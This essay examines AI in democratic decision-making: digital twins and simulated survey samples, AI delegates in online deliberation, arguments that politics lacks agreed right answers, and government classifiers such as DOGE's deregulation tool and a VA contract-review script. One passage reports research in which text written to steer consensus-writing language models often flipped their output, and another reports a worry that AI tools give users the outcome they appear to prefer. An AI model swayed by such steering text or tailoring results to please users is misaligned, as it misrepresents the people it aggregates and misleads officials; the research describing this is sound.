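In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports a test of Hidalgo's idea that he carried out with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals on a website. The 67 proposals came from the candidates' programmes. A volunteer might have to choose between curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies.

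The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. For each person in the other half, the models received only a short description (age, sex, education, home city and political leaning) and had to predict which proposal that person had picked. They were right about 70 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models are twins of these people only in a loose sense, because they were given nothing about a person's other choices, so two people with the same description would get the same predictions.

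A simple rule based on party allegiance would predict that left-wing volunteers always pick proposals from the programme of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and that right-wing volunteers always pick those of Jair Bolsonaro. The models predicted choices more accurately than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same programme, where party allegiance is no help.

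The predictions helped most when the researchers used only a few volunteers' answers. The answers of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With answers from a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions improved the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. This makes the method attractive for a town that can't afford a proper survey, but the gains were measured on 267 volunteers who don't represent Brazil.

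### Knowing the proposals or knowing the people

A model can predict many choices correctly with very little information about the people making them, because some proposals are popular with nearly everyone. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) tested predictions of choices made by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. In Chile, a rule that ignored who was choosing and always picked the proposal that had done better in earlier comparisons was right 67.9% of the time. On the same choices, three language models were right between 53.0% and 61.4% of the time, depending on the model and the wording. Adding people's age, education and similar details to the popularity rule raised its accuracy to only 68.7%.

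The comparison puts these models at a disadvantage because, unlike the models in the earlier Brazilian study, they had not been trained on other participants' choices. But it also raises a doubt about the Brazilian result. Fine-tuning on half the volunteers would have taught a model which proposals were popular, and predicting choices more accurately than party allegiance does not show that it learned much more than that.

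The popularity rule would be a terrible way to vote on people's behalf, however accurate it is. If 68% of people prefer one proposal to another, the rule casts everyone's vote for that proposal, which is right for the 68% but against the wishes of the other 32%, and the count shows unanimous support. Language models tend to make a milder version of the same mistake. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia mapped the political preferences of real and simulated people from their choices, the simulated people's positions varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real people's.

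Details that should make no difference also changed the predictions. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31% of the models' choices. In another test, the prompt gave each person's position on a numbered left-right scale without saying which end was which. In Chile, the model's predictions of which proposals divide left from right then correlated negatively with the real divisions (−0.44), meaning it had partly reversed the two sides. Labelling the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to 0.41. The share of individual choices it predicted correctly rose by only 4.2 percentage points, so anyone checking only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

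### How much a longer interview helps

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later, and 79.5% of the answers were the same. It would be unreasonable to expect a twin to do much better than that. The latest version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

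| Source of the prediction | Share of answers that match the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details added only about one percentage point to the accuracy of guessing the most common answer. The interview and the survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well, because removing 80% of the transcript at random lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

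*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results, even though its twins had each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from news sharing to views on hiring software, and scored how close each twin's answer came to the person's. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 83%, so even random answers averaged 62.9%. The full twins scored 74.8%, twins with only demographic details 74.6%, and a model with no information about the person 73.4%. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and the person's was only about 0.20 on average, and lower still on political questions.

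The two studies probably disagree because of what the twins had to predict. Most of the 500 questions tested personality, reasoning and economic preferences, while the new studies asked about other things. Park and colleagues had asked people about their lives and their views on society, and also gave some twins the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. A better language model may explain part of the gap, but Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the results stayed modest. If the difference in questions is the reason, a twin could do well on abortion or taxes, where Dana has already said what she thinks, but badly on the many questions governments face that nobody had thought of when she gave the interview.

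The errors were also systematic. The twins that Peng and colleagues built were more willing than the people they modelled to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A city that consulted such twins about a health levy could easily conclude that voters would approve a levy they would actually reject.

### How an accurate forecast picks the wrong winner

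Suppose 520 people in a town of 1,000 support option A and 480 support option B, and an AI delegate votes for each person. If the delegates are right about 75% of the people on each side, they correctly cast 390 votes for A and wrongly cast another 120 for A on behalf of B's supporters. A still wins, with 510 votes, or 51%. The delegates get a quarter of the votes wrong, but most of these mistakes cancel out because A loses 130 votes and gains 120.

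If the delegates are instead right about 70% of A's supporters and 80% of B's, A keeps 364 of its own votes and gains only 96 by mistake. A then loses with 460 votes, or 46%, even though 748 of the 1,000 votes are correct, almost exactly as many as before.

| Accuracy for A's supporters | Accuracy for B's supporters | Predicted support for A |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 51% |
| 72.5% | 77.5% | 48.5% |
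| 70% | 80% | 46% |

With these numbers, each percentage point of difference in accuracy between the two sides costs A half a point of support, so a gap of just over two points is enough to change the winner. The general formula for predicted support is

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

where s is A's true support and a and b are the accuracies for A's and B's supporters.

If the town knew both accuracies, it could work backwards from 46% to the true 52%. But it would have to know them very precisely. If officials believed that the delegates were right about 73% of A's supporters instead of 70%, their corrected figure would be 49%, and A would still lose. To measure that 70% to within three points, they would need to ask about 900 of A's supporters what they really wanted, and with that much effort they could run an ordinary poll instead.

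Gaps of this size are common. In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people who had been to college better than those who hadn't. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that besides asking whether a twin is accurate, one has to ask "accurate for whom". Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

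Better data can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In the study by Park and colleagues, the difference between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographic details alone and 5.2 points with the interview and survey answers. People's own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so some people may be harder to predict because their answers are less stable. Even so, the remaining gap would be more than enough to change the result of a close vote if it lined up with the two sides.

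### Simulated survey samples

Some researchers and polling firms simulate a whole survey sample rather than predict what a particular person would say. They give a language model a description such as "woman, thirties, college degree", have it fill in a questionnaire, and repeat this for hundreds of invented people. This is called a silicon sample, and it costs much less than surveying real people.

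AI-simulated survey answers can come close to overall public opinion but misjudge the opinions of particular groups. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated approval rating for President Trump was about four points off the real one. But simulated opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents was off by roughly 15 points on average, and errors for small subgroups reached 30. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but researchers without a commercial interest have found similar problems. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that simulated answers were least reliable when the description concerned race, and advises against using simulated group opinions in policy.

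It is less clear what kind of mistake the models make about groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls the simulated population a "caricature", because country and other parts of a person's identity determined the answers far more tightly than in reality. This fits with twins being too much alike, since a model can exaggerate the differences between groups while erasing the differences within them. But in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replacing a simulated person's whole demographic identity barely changed the answers. The models may be inconsistent. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that the errors favour different groups depending on the model and the topic. If so, a polling firm can't fix them with one standard correction, as it might for a survey that always reaches too few young men.

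Accuracy also varies by topic. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that errors in estimating average opinion were almost twice as large on immigration as on moral questions. A simulated person's pattern of answers overlapped with that of the real person it was modelled on only about 40% of the time.

A sample can also match every total but be wrong about which views people hold together. In one hypothetical town, half the residents want lower taxes, the other half want more spending on buses, and nobody wants both. A simulated town where the two wishes are unrelated would have the same totals, but a quarter of its residents would want both. A mayor who relied on the simulation might offer lower taxes and more buses together, a package that no real resident wants.

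Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this by comparing each real respondent's answers with those of the most similar simulated respondent. They tested six language models on two American surveys with 100 questions each. In the main tests, all six did worse than a simple program that used the real totals for each question to draw each answer separately, the same method that produced the imaginary town above. Stronger models and different settings sometimes matched that program, but none beat a statistical model that also accounted for which answers tend to go together. The simple program and the statistical model both had the advantage of using the real answers, which a city without a survey wouldn't have.

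Newer systems can be useful for rougher questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. That might be accurate enough to help a city identify which districts are likely to object to a new tram before it consults them. It can't replace a vote, because knowing that one district objects more than another doesn't show whether a majority objects in either.

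### Sending a delegate to a discussion

A delegate that takes part in a discussion has a harder task than a twin answering a survey, because it also has to put its user's views into words. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the statements proposed so far. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. The user doesn't have to be present or even know about the discussion.

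Delegates that acted alone wrote rather similar opinions. The average similarity between two opinions in the same discussion was 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when users first completed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical safety governance is". The delegates were probably filling gaps in their notes with whatever the underlying language model would have written anyway.

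Delegates with longer user profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of 0.15), although people with long profiles may have had more in common to begin with. The comparison with topic interviews also rests on only 33 opinions, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Still, asking Dana about the tram before speaking for her on it seems more promising than asking her more about everything else.

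Users could correct a delegate at any time, and the site sent them a weekly email encouraging them to do so. Only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. Low and colleagues can't tell whether the other 83 were satisfied or never looked. A city that relied on corrections to keep its delegates accurate would have the same problem.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind asked people how they felt about being represented by AI. The 746 American participants helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion themselves, having a delegate interview them and speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was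 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI.

Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the process about as fair when a delegate took part for them, and they generally agreed that the delegate had represented their opinions accurately. One participant was less happy, saying, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The discussion people joined themselves was with four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how delegates compare with a real meeting of residents. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare the two in the abstract, opinion split evenly.

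People who took part in person also changed their minds more. Their preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 for those who sent a delegate. The difference is small but relevant, because a delegate represents the views its user held before the discussion started.

An AI delegate's influence depended on how its owner instructed it. In 5,947 discussions among delegates for simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes when that person told the delegate to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later in the round also helped. The language model mattered too, with people represented by Claude getting more of what they wanted and those represented by Mistral getting less. If the same holds for real people, residents who know how to instruct an AI, or can pay for a better one, would have more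 say than their neighbours even though each has one delegate. Longer messages might help only while few people ask for them, but Anthis and colleagues didn't test what happens when everyone does.

Someone who wants more influence could try to manipulate the software that combines everyone's views. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on language models that write a consensus statement from people's written opinions, using data from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. Text written to steer the model often changed which side the statement supported, and this was easiest when the group was evenly divided. A set of defences reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it, and they sometimes changed the statement even when nobody was trying to manipulate it.

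## Why political judgements have no agreed right answers to learn from

If an AI delegate predicts that a resident would vote against higher parking charges, the city can check by asking her, but it can't check in the same way whether it should raise the charges. A model can learn what people say about a policy, but it is much less clear what data would let it learn whether the policy is good.

### The argument from missing ground truth

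The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger think this rules out using algorithms to set a society's goals. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system that learns to make decisions needs correct answers to learn from.
2. In politics, people disagree about what a good outcome is.
3. It is often hard to tell whether a decision caused an outcome, and the public may judge the decision on other grounds anyway.
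4. Political situations are often new, and people come to see old ones differently.

They conclude that democracy is largely a way of finding out what a society's goals should be, whereas an optimiser needs a goal before it can start. The argument works much better for some policies than for others, as the examples of reducing robberies and writing an abortion law show.

A bank's credit model has good answers to learn from, because the bank knows which past borrowers repaid. A city that wants fewer robberies can likewise use its crime records to train a model to predict where they are likely. The records are incomplete, but whether a robbery happened is a matter of fact. There are also facts about which abortion laws passed, which were popular and which the courts upheld, but none of them shows that a law was right.

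A system can learn without correct answers. DeepMind's software for dividing money learned from simulated players' votes, without being given the right division. But it still needed a definition of success, and König and Wenzelburger's argument depends only on that need.

Almost everyone wants fewer robberies, but people disagree about what the city should give up to achieve that. Stopping more people in the street, for example, may prevent some robberies while restricting innocent people's liberty. With abortion, people disagree even about what the problem is. Some want the law to protect a woman's control over her own body, and others want it to protect the foetus. If the number of abortions fell by half, one side might call the law a success and the other might take the fall as a sign that women were being refused care.

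Even when people agree on a goal, it can be hard to tell how much a decision contributed to the outcome. Suppose robberies fall from 500 to 400 a year after a city adds police patrols, while in a similar city without new patrols they fall from 500 to 420. The patrols then probably prevented about 20 robberies rather than 100. Voters may not make this comparison, and König and Wenzelburger add that supporters of a rival party may give the government no credit at all. This is a good reason not to train a model on public satisfaction with the police, but the city can still train it on the number of robberies. Researchers can also measure how an abortion law affects women's health, but many people would keep the same opinion of the law whatever the results.

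Political decisions can be too novel for past cases to be much help. A large city may have thousands of past robberies to learn from, although old patterns become less useful as people stop carrying cash. But a country might change its abortion law only once in a generation, and by then people may think differently about the roles of men and women. König and Wenzelburger use this change in views as an example of how a society can come to see an issue in a new way.

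### Turning politics into data

In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) point out that no AI can work with a legislature until its developers choose how to represent it as numbers. One option they describe is a network in which each point is a politician, a lobbyist or a voter, and each line is a relationship between two of them. The developers then have to choose what to record about each person, such as seniority or budget, and what counts as a relationship. Depending on that choice, two members who trust each other because they were at school together may have no line between them.

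The developers also need labels, and the easiest to find is whether a bill became law. John Nay used this label in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) to train a model that estimates the probability that a bill in the US Congress will pass. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, only 2,513 became law, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right more than 96% of the time. Estimating each bill's chances is harder and more useful than that, but the label doesn't distinguish a law that everyone came to regret from one that saved thousands of lives.

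This does no harm as long as people use the model only for forecasting. In the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside Legislation Lab*, however, Nay explains that the reasons behind a prediction also show how policymakers can make a bill more likely to pass. That helps someone who already wants the bill, but an optimiser that treated passing as the goal might recommend removing whatever made the bill worth passing.

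Even sorting bills by topic requires judgement. The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) assigns each item, such as a bill or a congressional hearing, to one of 220 subtopics. In 2019 the project moved items that mention abortion from "right to privacy" to a subtopic on discrimination by gender and sexual orientation, but left abortion rights among the examples under privacy. The international Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* puts abortion rights under privacy. Someone who thinks abortion takes a life would probably object to both headings. The *Topics Codebook* also has a subtopic called "anti-government activities", whose examples include investigations of people who protested against the Vietnam War. Many of those protesters would have said they opposed the war rather than the government.

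Each item can have only one topic. If a bill is equally about drinking water and hydroelectric power, it gets whichever topic has the lower number, a rule the researchers themselves call arbitrary. They need a rule like this to count topics consistently from 1947 onwards, and its arbitrariness may not matter much for that purpose. It would matter more if a government used the same labels to decide which committee or department should deal with a bill.

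For *Measuring the Policy Content of Congressional and American State Legislation*, Dee and Garlick (2025) trained a model on bills that people had sorted by topic. Many bills have identical titles, so Dee and Garlick could check how often people had given the same title different topics. The disagreement rate was 1.7% for private bills, which usually concern a particular person, but 20.2% for civil rights and 21.5% for macroeconomics. The model scored about 90 out of 100 overall but did worse on the topics where people disagreed more.

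A higher score would not necessarily make the model better. Dee and Garlick point out that if the human labels are inconsistent 10% of the time, a model that reproduces them perfectly will be too. Some of the "errors" made by the model tested here are also defensible, such as putting tax administration under macroeconomics when the official answer is government operations.

### Votes as evidence of what politicians believe

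Votes in parliament seem to be firmer evidence because a yes or a no needs no interpretation. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could place 225 members of Switzerland's lower house on a left–right scale. The correct answers came from a statistical model that reduced 1,000 votes to one number per member. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, put the members in nearly the right order without seeing any examples (a correlation of 0.94). Giving every member their party's average score did better, at 0.97, although that average came from those same votes.

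The language model generally placed the Greens further left than their voting records did. Yuan and colleagues explain that the Greens often voted closer to the centre in those years to strengthen their alliances with centrist members. The test scores this difference as an error by the model, but if "ideology" means what politicians believe, the model's placement may have been more accurate than the one based on votes.

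Members may also vote differently when people are watching. Hug's *Party pressure in roll call votes* found that members of the same Swiss chamber took more left-wing positions when their votes were visible. Many parliaments record only some votes by name, and Carrubba, Gabel and Hug's *Legislative voting behavior, seen and unseen* argues that these votes are a particularly poor sample for judging how much influence parties have. But *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes* found no large change in how united the European Parliament's main groups were when it began recording all final votes on legislation in 2009.

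### Who decides what counts as extremist

A government might want a classifier that finds extremist posts online. *IYKYK* (2025) defines extremism as ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) defines "radical content" as expressing a radical perspective against a political, social or religious system. A peaceful campaign to abolish the monarchy could meet the second definition but not the first. A pro-government militia that calls for attacks on a minority would meet the first, but it is less clear that the militia opposes any system.

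People can agree on what words mean and still label the same posts differently. Riabi and colleagues had a contractor label posts from social media and forums, then had two trained linguists label many of them again. Agreement on how radical a post was reached 0.50 for French posts and 0.26 for English ones, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately left the linguists room for their own judgement, so stricter instructions would probably have raised these figures.

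They also tested how much the choice of labels affected a model that rated how strongly French posts called for action. The combined labels in this table come from a method that gives more weight to labellers it estimates to be reliable. Scores are out of 100:

| Labels used for training | Score against the contractor's labels | Score against the combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's | 65.7 | 50.3 |
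| Combined | 53.2 | 57.9 |

The model trained on the contractor's labels scores 15 points lower when someone else's labels count as correct. A company could make it look like the better or the worse product by choosing whose labels to test it against.

Training labellers to agree makes the data more consistent, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. Under the American codebook, new staff train until they agree with previous staff about 95% of the time on major topics. This is sensible if the aim is a consistent record, but if the previous staff had treated every protest as extremism, the training would teach new staff to do the same.

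People also disagree about what is "fair". In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, this seemed a sound objective until people asked whether it discriminated against the elderly, ignored medical urgency or treated some demographic groups unfairly. After several rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten factors. This supports König and Wenzelburger's view that people discover their goals by arguing about them. It also shows that argument can produce a formula people are willing to use, at least until someone raises a new objection.

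### Making decisions without a right answer

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* warns that research on improving democracy with AI often relies on unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One common assumption is that a vote is a way of finding the correct answer, so a better way of finding it could replace the vote. This assumption is open to question if political questions have no agreed right answers.

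The computer scientist Edward Felten said in *Machine Learning Meets Public Policy*, a 2018 talk to machine-learning researchers, that democracy "is not a search for truth" but "an algorithm for resolving disagreements". A vote can settle any question without the voters first agreeing on the facts or giving a coherent explanation.

Felten illustrated this with three voters and two bills. Suppose one bill pays for buses and the other for libraries. The numbers show how much each voter gains or loses:

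| Voter | Buses | Libraries | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bob | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Charlie | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 2–1 |

Every voter is consistent, but the group approves each bill separately and rejects the two together. A model trained on these votes as correct answers couldn't learn the group's view of what is good for the town, because the group has no such view, only three people's views and a rule for combining them.

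Felten's claim goes too far if it means that truth doesn't matter. Democracy's *The New Libertarian Elitists* describes cognitive science research which found that people biased towards their own side can still make good decisions together, partly because they are good at spotting nonsense from the other side. When a council argues about whether a bridge is safe, there is a right answer, and debate may help to find it. Felten allows for this, since he told his audience to combine their knowledge with what other people know and want. "Resolving" is also a strong word for what a vote does. Wichers argues in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that democracy was never meant to resolve our disagreements. The two positions are compatible if a vote settles what the town will do and leaves people free to keep disagreeing about whether it was wise.

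The philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, thinks the obstacle is a limit on what algorithms can know. In his view, a decision is political when it is still unclear what to do after people have gathered all the evidence and heard all the experts, so more data can't remove the need to choose. "Democracy exists because of not knowing," he writes. People who know they may be wrong have good reason to want criticism, rival parties and a chance to reverse earlier decisions. Innerarity accepts that a government could hand such decisions to an AI anyway, but he thinks the AI would decide badly.

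Amoore's *Machine learning political orders* (2022) focuses more on what people lose when a government treats a political question as a machine-learning problem. Developers begin with a target, such as a cap on immigration, and adjust the model until its output fits. Once the target is fixed, people can argue about how much weight each input should have, but no longer about what a border is for. The model then reduces many possible answers to a single output, such as a "high risk" rating for a visa applicant, and Amoore argues that this excludes other political claims. The applicant might have objected that the category itself was unjust, but a risk score cannot represent that objection.

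This danger is real, but it also exists in a parliament, which passes one budget and rejects the rest. The difference is that the opposition's budget is usually on the public record, with reasons, and its supporters can try again next year. People can also challenge a model's output, so it doesn't silence everybody. Amoore describes how campaigners took legal action in 2020 against a British system that sorted visa applications by risk, and the Home Office agreed to stop using nationality as an input. She doubts that this was enough, because a model can draw similar conclusions from other information, such as travel history.

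### What newer models change

Some of these objections describe older technology. Innerarity writes about "if… then" rules and a 0/1 logic that can't handle ambiguity, and he compares a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures with a machine that needs an enormous number. Amoore had explained a year earlier that deep learning doesn't depend on such handwritten rules. Current language models handle context and ambiguous wording far better than the systems Innerarity describes, and can often apply a new category after reading a paragraph about it.

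This weakens the premise about novelty more than any of the others. A model can explain what a new abortion bill would change, and why each side might object to it, without many earlier abortion laws to learn from. It can also reproduce much of how people in a particular country see politics. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that language models reproduced the links between Czech voters' education, age and choice of party, and that their descriptions of the parties matched experts' placements.

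The same paper cautions that every Czech election produces thousands of articles connecting voters' backgrounds with their choices, so the models "needed only to compress" what others had written. No such literature exists for a policy that no country has tried. A model can reason about the policy's effects, as an economist can, but neither has a record of them to learn from. Understanding both sides of the abortion debate also does not show which side is right.

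### Predicting a spread of judgements

Another reply is that a model doesn't have to choose one right answer. If people disagree about whether a post is extremist, the model can learn how many people would say so. Suppose 40 out of 100 labellers call a post extremist. The usual method keeps only the majority's answer, "not extremist", and throws the other 40 opinions away. A developer can instead train the model on the share itself. If q is the share of labellers who say yes and p is the model's prediction, a common penalty for getting it wrong is

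−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q, so the model does best by predicting 40%. The model now has a correct answer to learn, because the share of people who hold an opinion is a matter of fact.

Even models trained on single labels can show where a category fits poorly. Dee and Garlick's model gives each topic a confidence score, and for an Illinois bill about driving farm vehicles on the road, the scores were split between agriculture and transport. A researcher can review such bills and decide whether they belong in both topics.

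This is a considerable improvement, and it answers the complaint that a model must be trained as if everyone agreed. But someone still has to choose the people whose opinions count. Suppose that 70% of young labellers and 10% of old ones call the post extremist. That amounts to 40% of all labellers if half of them are young, but 22% if only a fifth are. A website that removes posts above 30% would remove this one only in the first case.

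Someone also has to choose the 30%. A prediction can show that the public is divided, but the website has to remove the post or leave it up. An abortion law can't be 60% in force either. It could be a compromise, such as a time limit, but the percentages don't show whether the compromise is fair or where the limit should be. König and Wenzelburger's first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A model can learn about disagreement without a single right answer, but turning what it has learned into a decision requires a standard that the data don't supply.

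### Politicians have no answer key either

Human politicians also have no agreed right answers to learn from. They pass laws that nobody can prove right, take credit for falls in crime they didn't cause, and face situations they have never seen before. If the lack of agreed answers made it impossible to decide well, neither parliaments nor software could do so. The lack of agreed answers therefore can't show that an algorithm would choose worse than a minister.

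Many policy questions are also largely factual. A city can find out whether a bus lane shortens journeys, and a good model may well predict it better than the transport committee. König and Wenzelburger accept this. They give the example of strong evidence that raising taxes in a financial crisis would destroy jobs, which should matter to anyone who wants people to have work. Even the abortion debate includes factual questions, such as whether a ban would reduce the number of abortions or mainly make them less safe. For such questions, the loose link they assume between decisions and outcomes is a practical difficulty that careful trials can reduce for people and machines alike.

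The strongest premise is that people disagree about what a good outcome is. Better models don't remove that disagreement, which arises even in the robbery example once someone asks how much liberty to give up for a safer street. This undermines one argument for letting a system make such choices, which is that it has proved more accurate than people. If a model matched the past decisions of judges, voters or experts on abortion 99% of the time, that would show how well it had learned their judgements, but people could still disagree about whether the country should follow them.

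## What happened when governments used AI to sort people, rules and opinions

Governments have used software to pick out rules to repeal, contracts to cancel and people to investigate, to grade pupils, and to work out what the public thinks. These tasks depend on right answers that people haven't agreed on. Each time, somebody had to choose the label the system would assign, and that choice often mattered more than the software.

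### Marking federal regulations for repeal

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* excerpts the slide presentation the Post obtained. The tool was supposed to go through about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. The widely repeated figure of about 100,000 regulations worth cutting is a forecast from the slides. DOGE set its goal of eliminating half of all federal mandates by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, before the tool had processed most of the rules.

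By then the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). A HUD employee told the Post that it made errors. The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* reports that, according to the slides, the tool also wrote "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The White House had not formally endorsed the whole plan.

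Documents released in 2026 give more detail on what the tool, also known as SweetREX, was meant to find. It would label each rule "keep, delete, or partial delete", according to a FedScoop story excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation Extermination’ Tool to HUD*. The goal, according to a document released by HUD (2026), is to remove anything that "may represent potential overreach" or adds unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress legislated. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that DOGE's programmers had it look for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications.

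Searching for rules that impose costs on private companies is different from searching for rules that no statute requires. A rule that makes landlords fit smoke alarms imposes a cost even if a statute requires it. Almost every rule costs somebody something, so a model that searches for costs will nearly always find some.

The instructions quoted by FedScoop made elimination "the default case", and HUD staff who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. A person familiar with the documents worried that AI tools tend to produce whatever outcome their user seems to prefer.

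The cuts fell far short of half. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found in March that the administration had erased only a handful of big-ticket rules. FedScoop's source couldn't tell from the documents whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. A model can mark a rule for repeal in seconds, but an American agency usually has to publish the proposed repeal, invite comments and justify its decision, which a court can overturn.

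### What 90% accuracy means for 1,000 rules

Suppose an agency has 1,000 rules, of which 100 are obsolete and 900 are still wanted. Its classifier is right 90% of the time about each kind, so it correctly marks 90 obsolete rules for repeal and mistakenly marks 90 wanted ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, even though half of the 180 rules marked for repeal are still wanted. This happens because there are nine times as many wanted rules as obsolete ones, so even a low error rate among them produces a lot of mistakes.

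The agency can change this by moving the threshold. Here are three possible settings:

| Threshold | Obsolete rules marked | Wanted rules marked | Share of marked rules still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 18 | 23% |
| Middle | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Loose | 98 | 270 | 73% |

As with the city's repair requests, the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If keeping an obsolete rule is as bad as losing a wanted one, the strict threshold is best, with 58 mistakes (40 obsolete rules kept and 18 wanted ones lost). The middle threshold produces 100 mistakes, as many as the agency would make by repealing nothing. But if keeping an obsolete rule is ten times as bad as losing a wanted one, the middle threshold does the least harm, and if it is thirty times as bad, the loose threshold does.

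A builder who fills in the same pointless form every week might well say thirty. A tenant whose smoke alarm depends on one of the wanted rules might say that losing that rule is far worse than any amount of paperwork. The two agree about how often the classifier makes each mistake but disagree about how much each mistake matters. More careful testing won't settle that disagreement, so the threshold is a political choice.

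Setting a quota makes this choice without discussion. If the agency has to remove half of its 1,000 rules, it must remove at least 400 wanted ones, even with a perfect classifier, because only 100 are obsolete. Nobody knows what share of American federal rules is obsolete, but a plan to cut half of them makes sense only if that share is very high or if losing wanted rules doesn't matter much.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

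In February 2025 Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote software for the review. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and the contracts it flagged. He wrote the first version on his second day, with an AI's help. He chose the label "MUNCHABLE" for contracts the department could do without, and the main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care.

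The tool used an older OpenAI model and showed it only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In one case the model found none of the details it was supposed to extract, treated the contract as one for administrative support, and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

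A current model could read the whole contract and would probably avoid most of these mistakes. Somebody would still have to tell it what counts as supporting patient care. Lavingia's tool flagged contracts for internet service because they were several steps removed from treating patients, but a modern hospital can't treat many patients without the internet.

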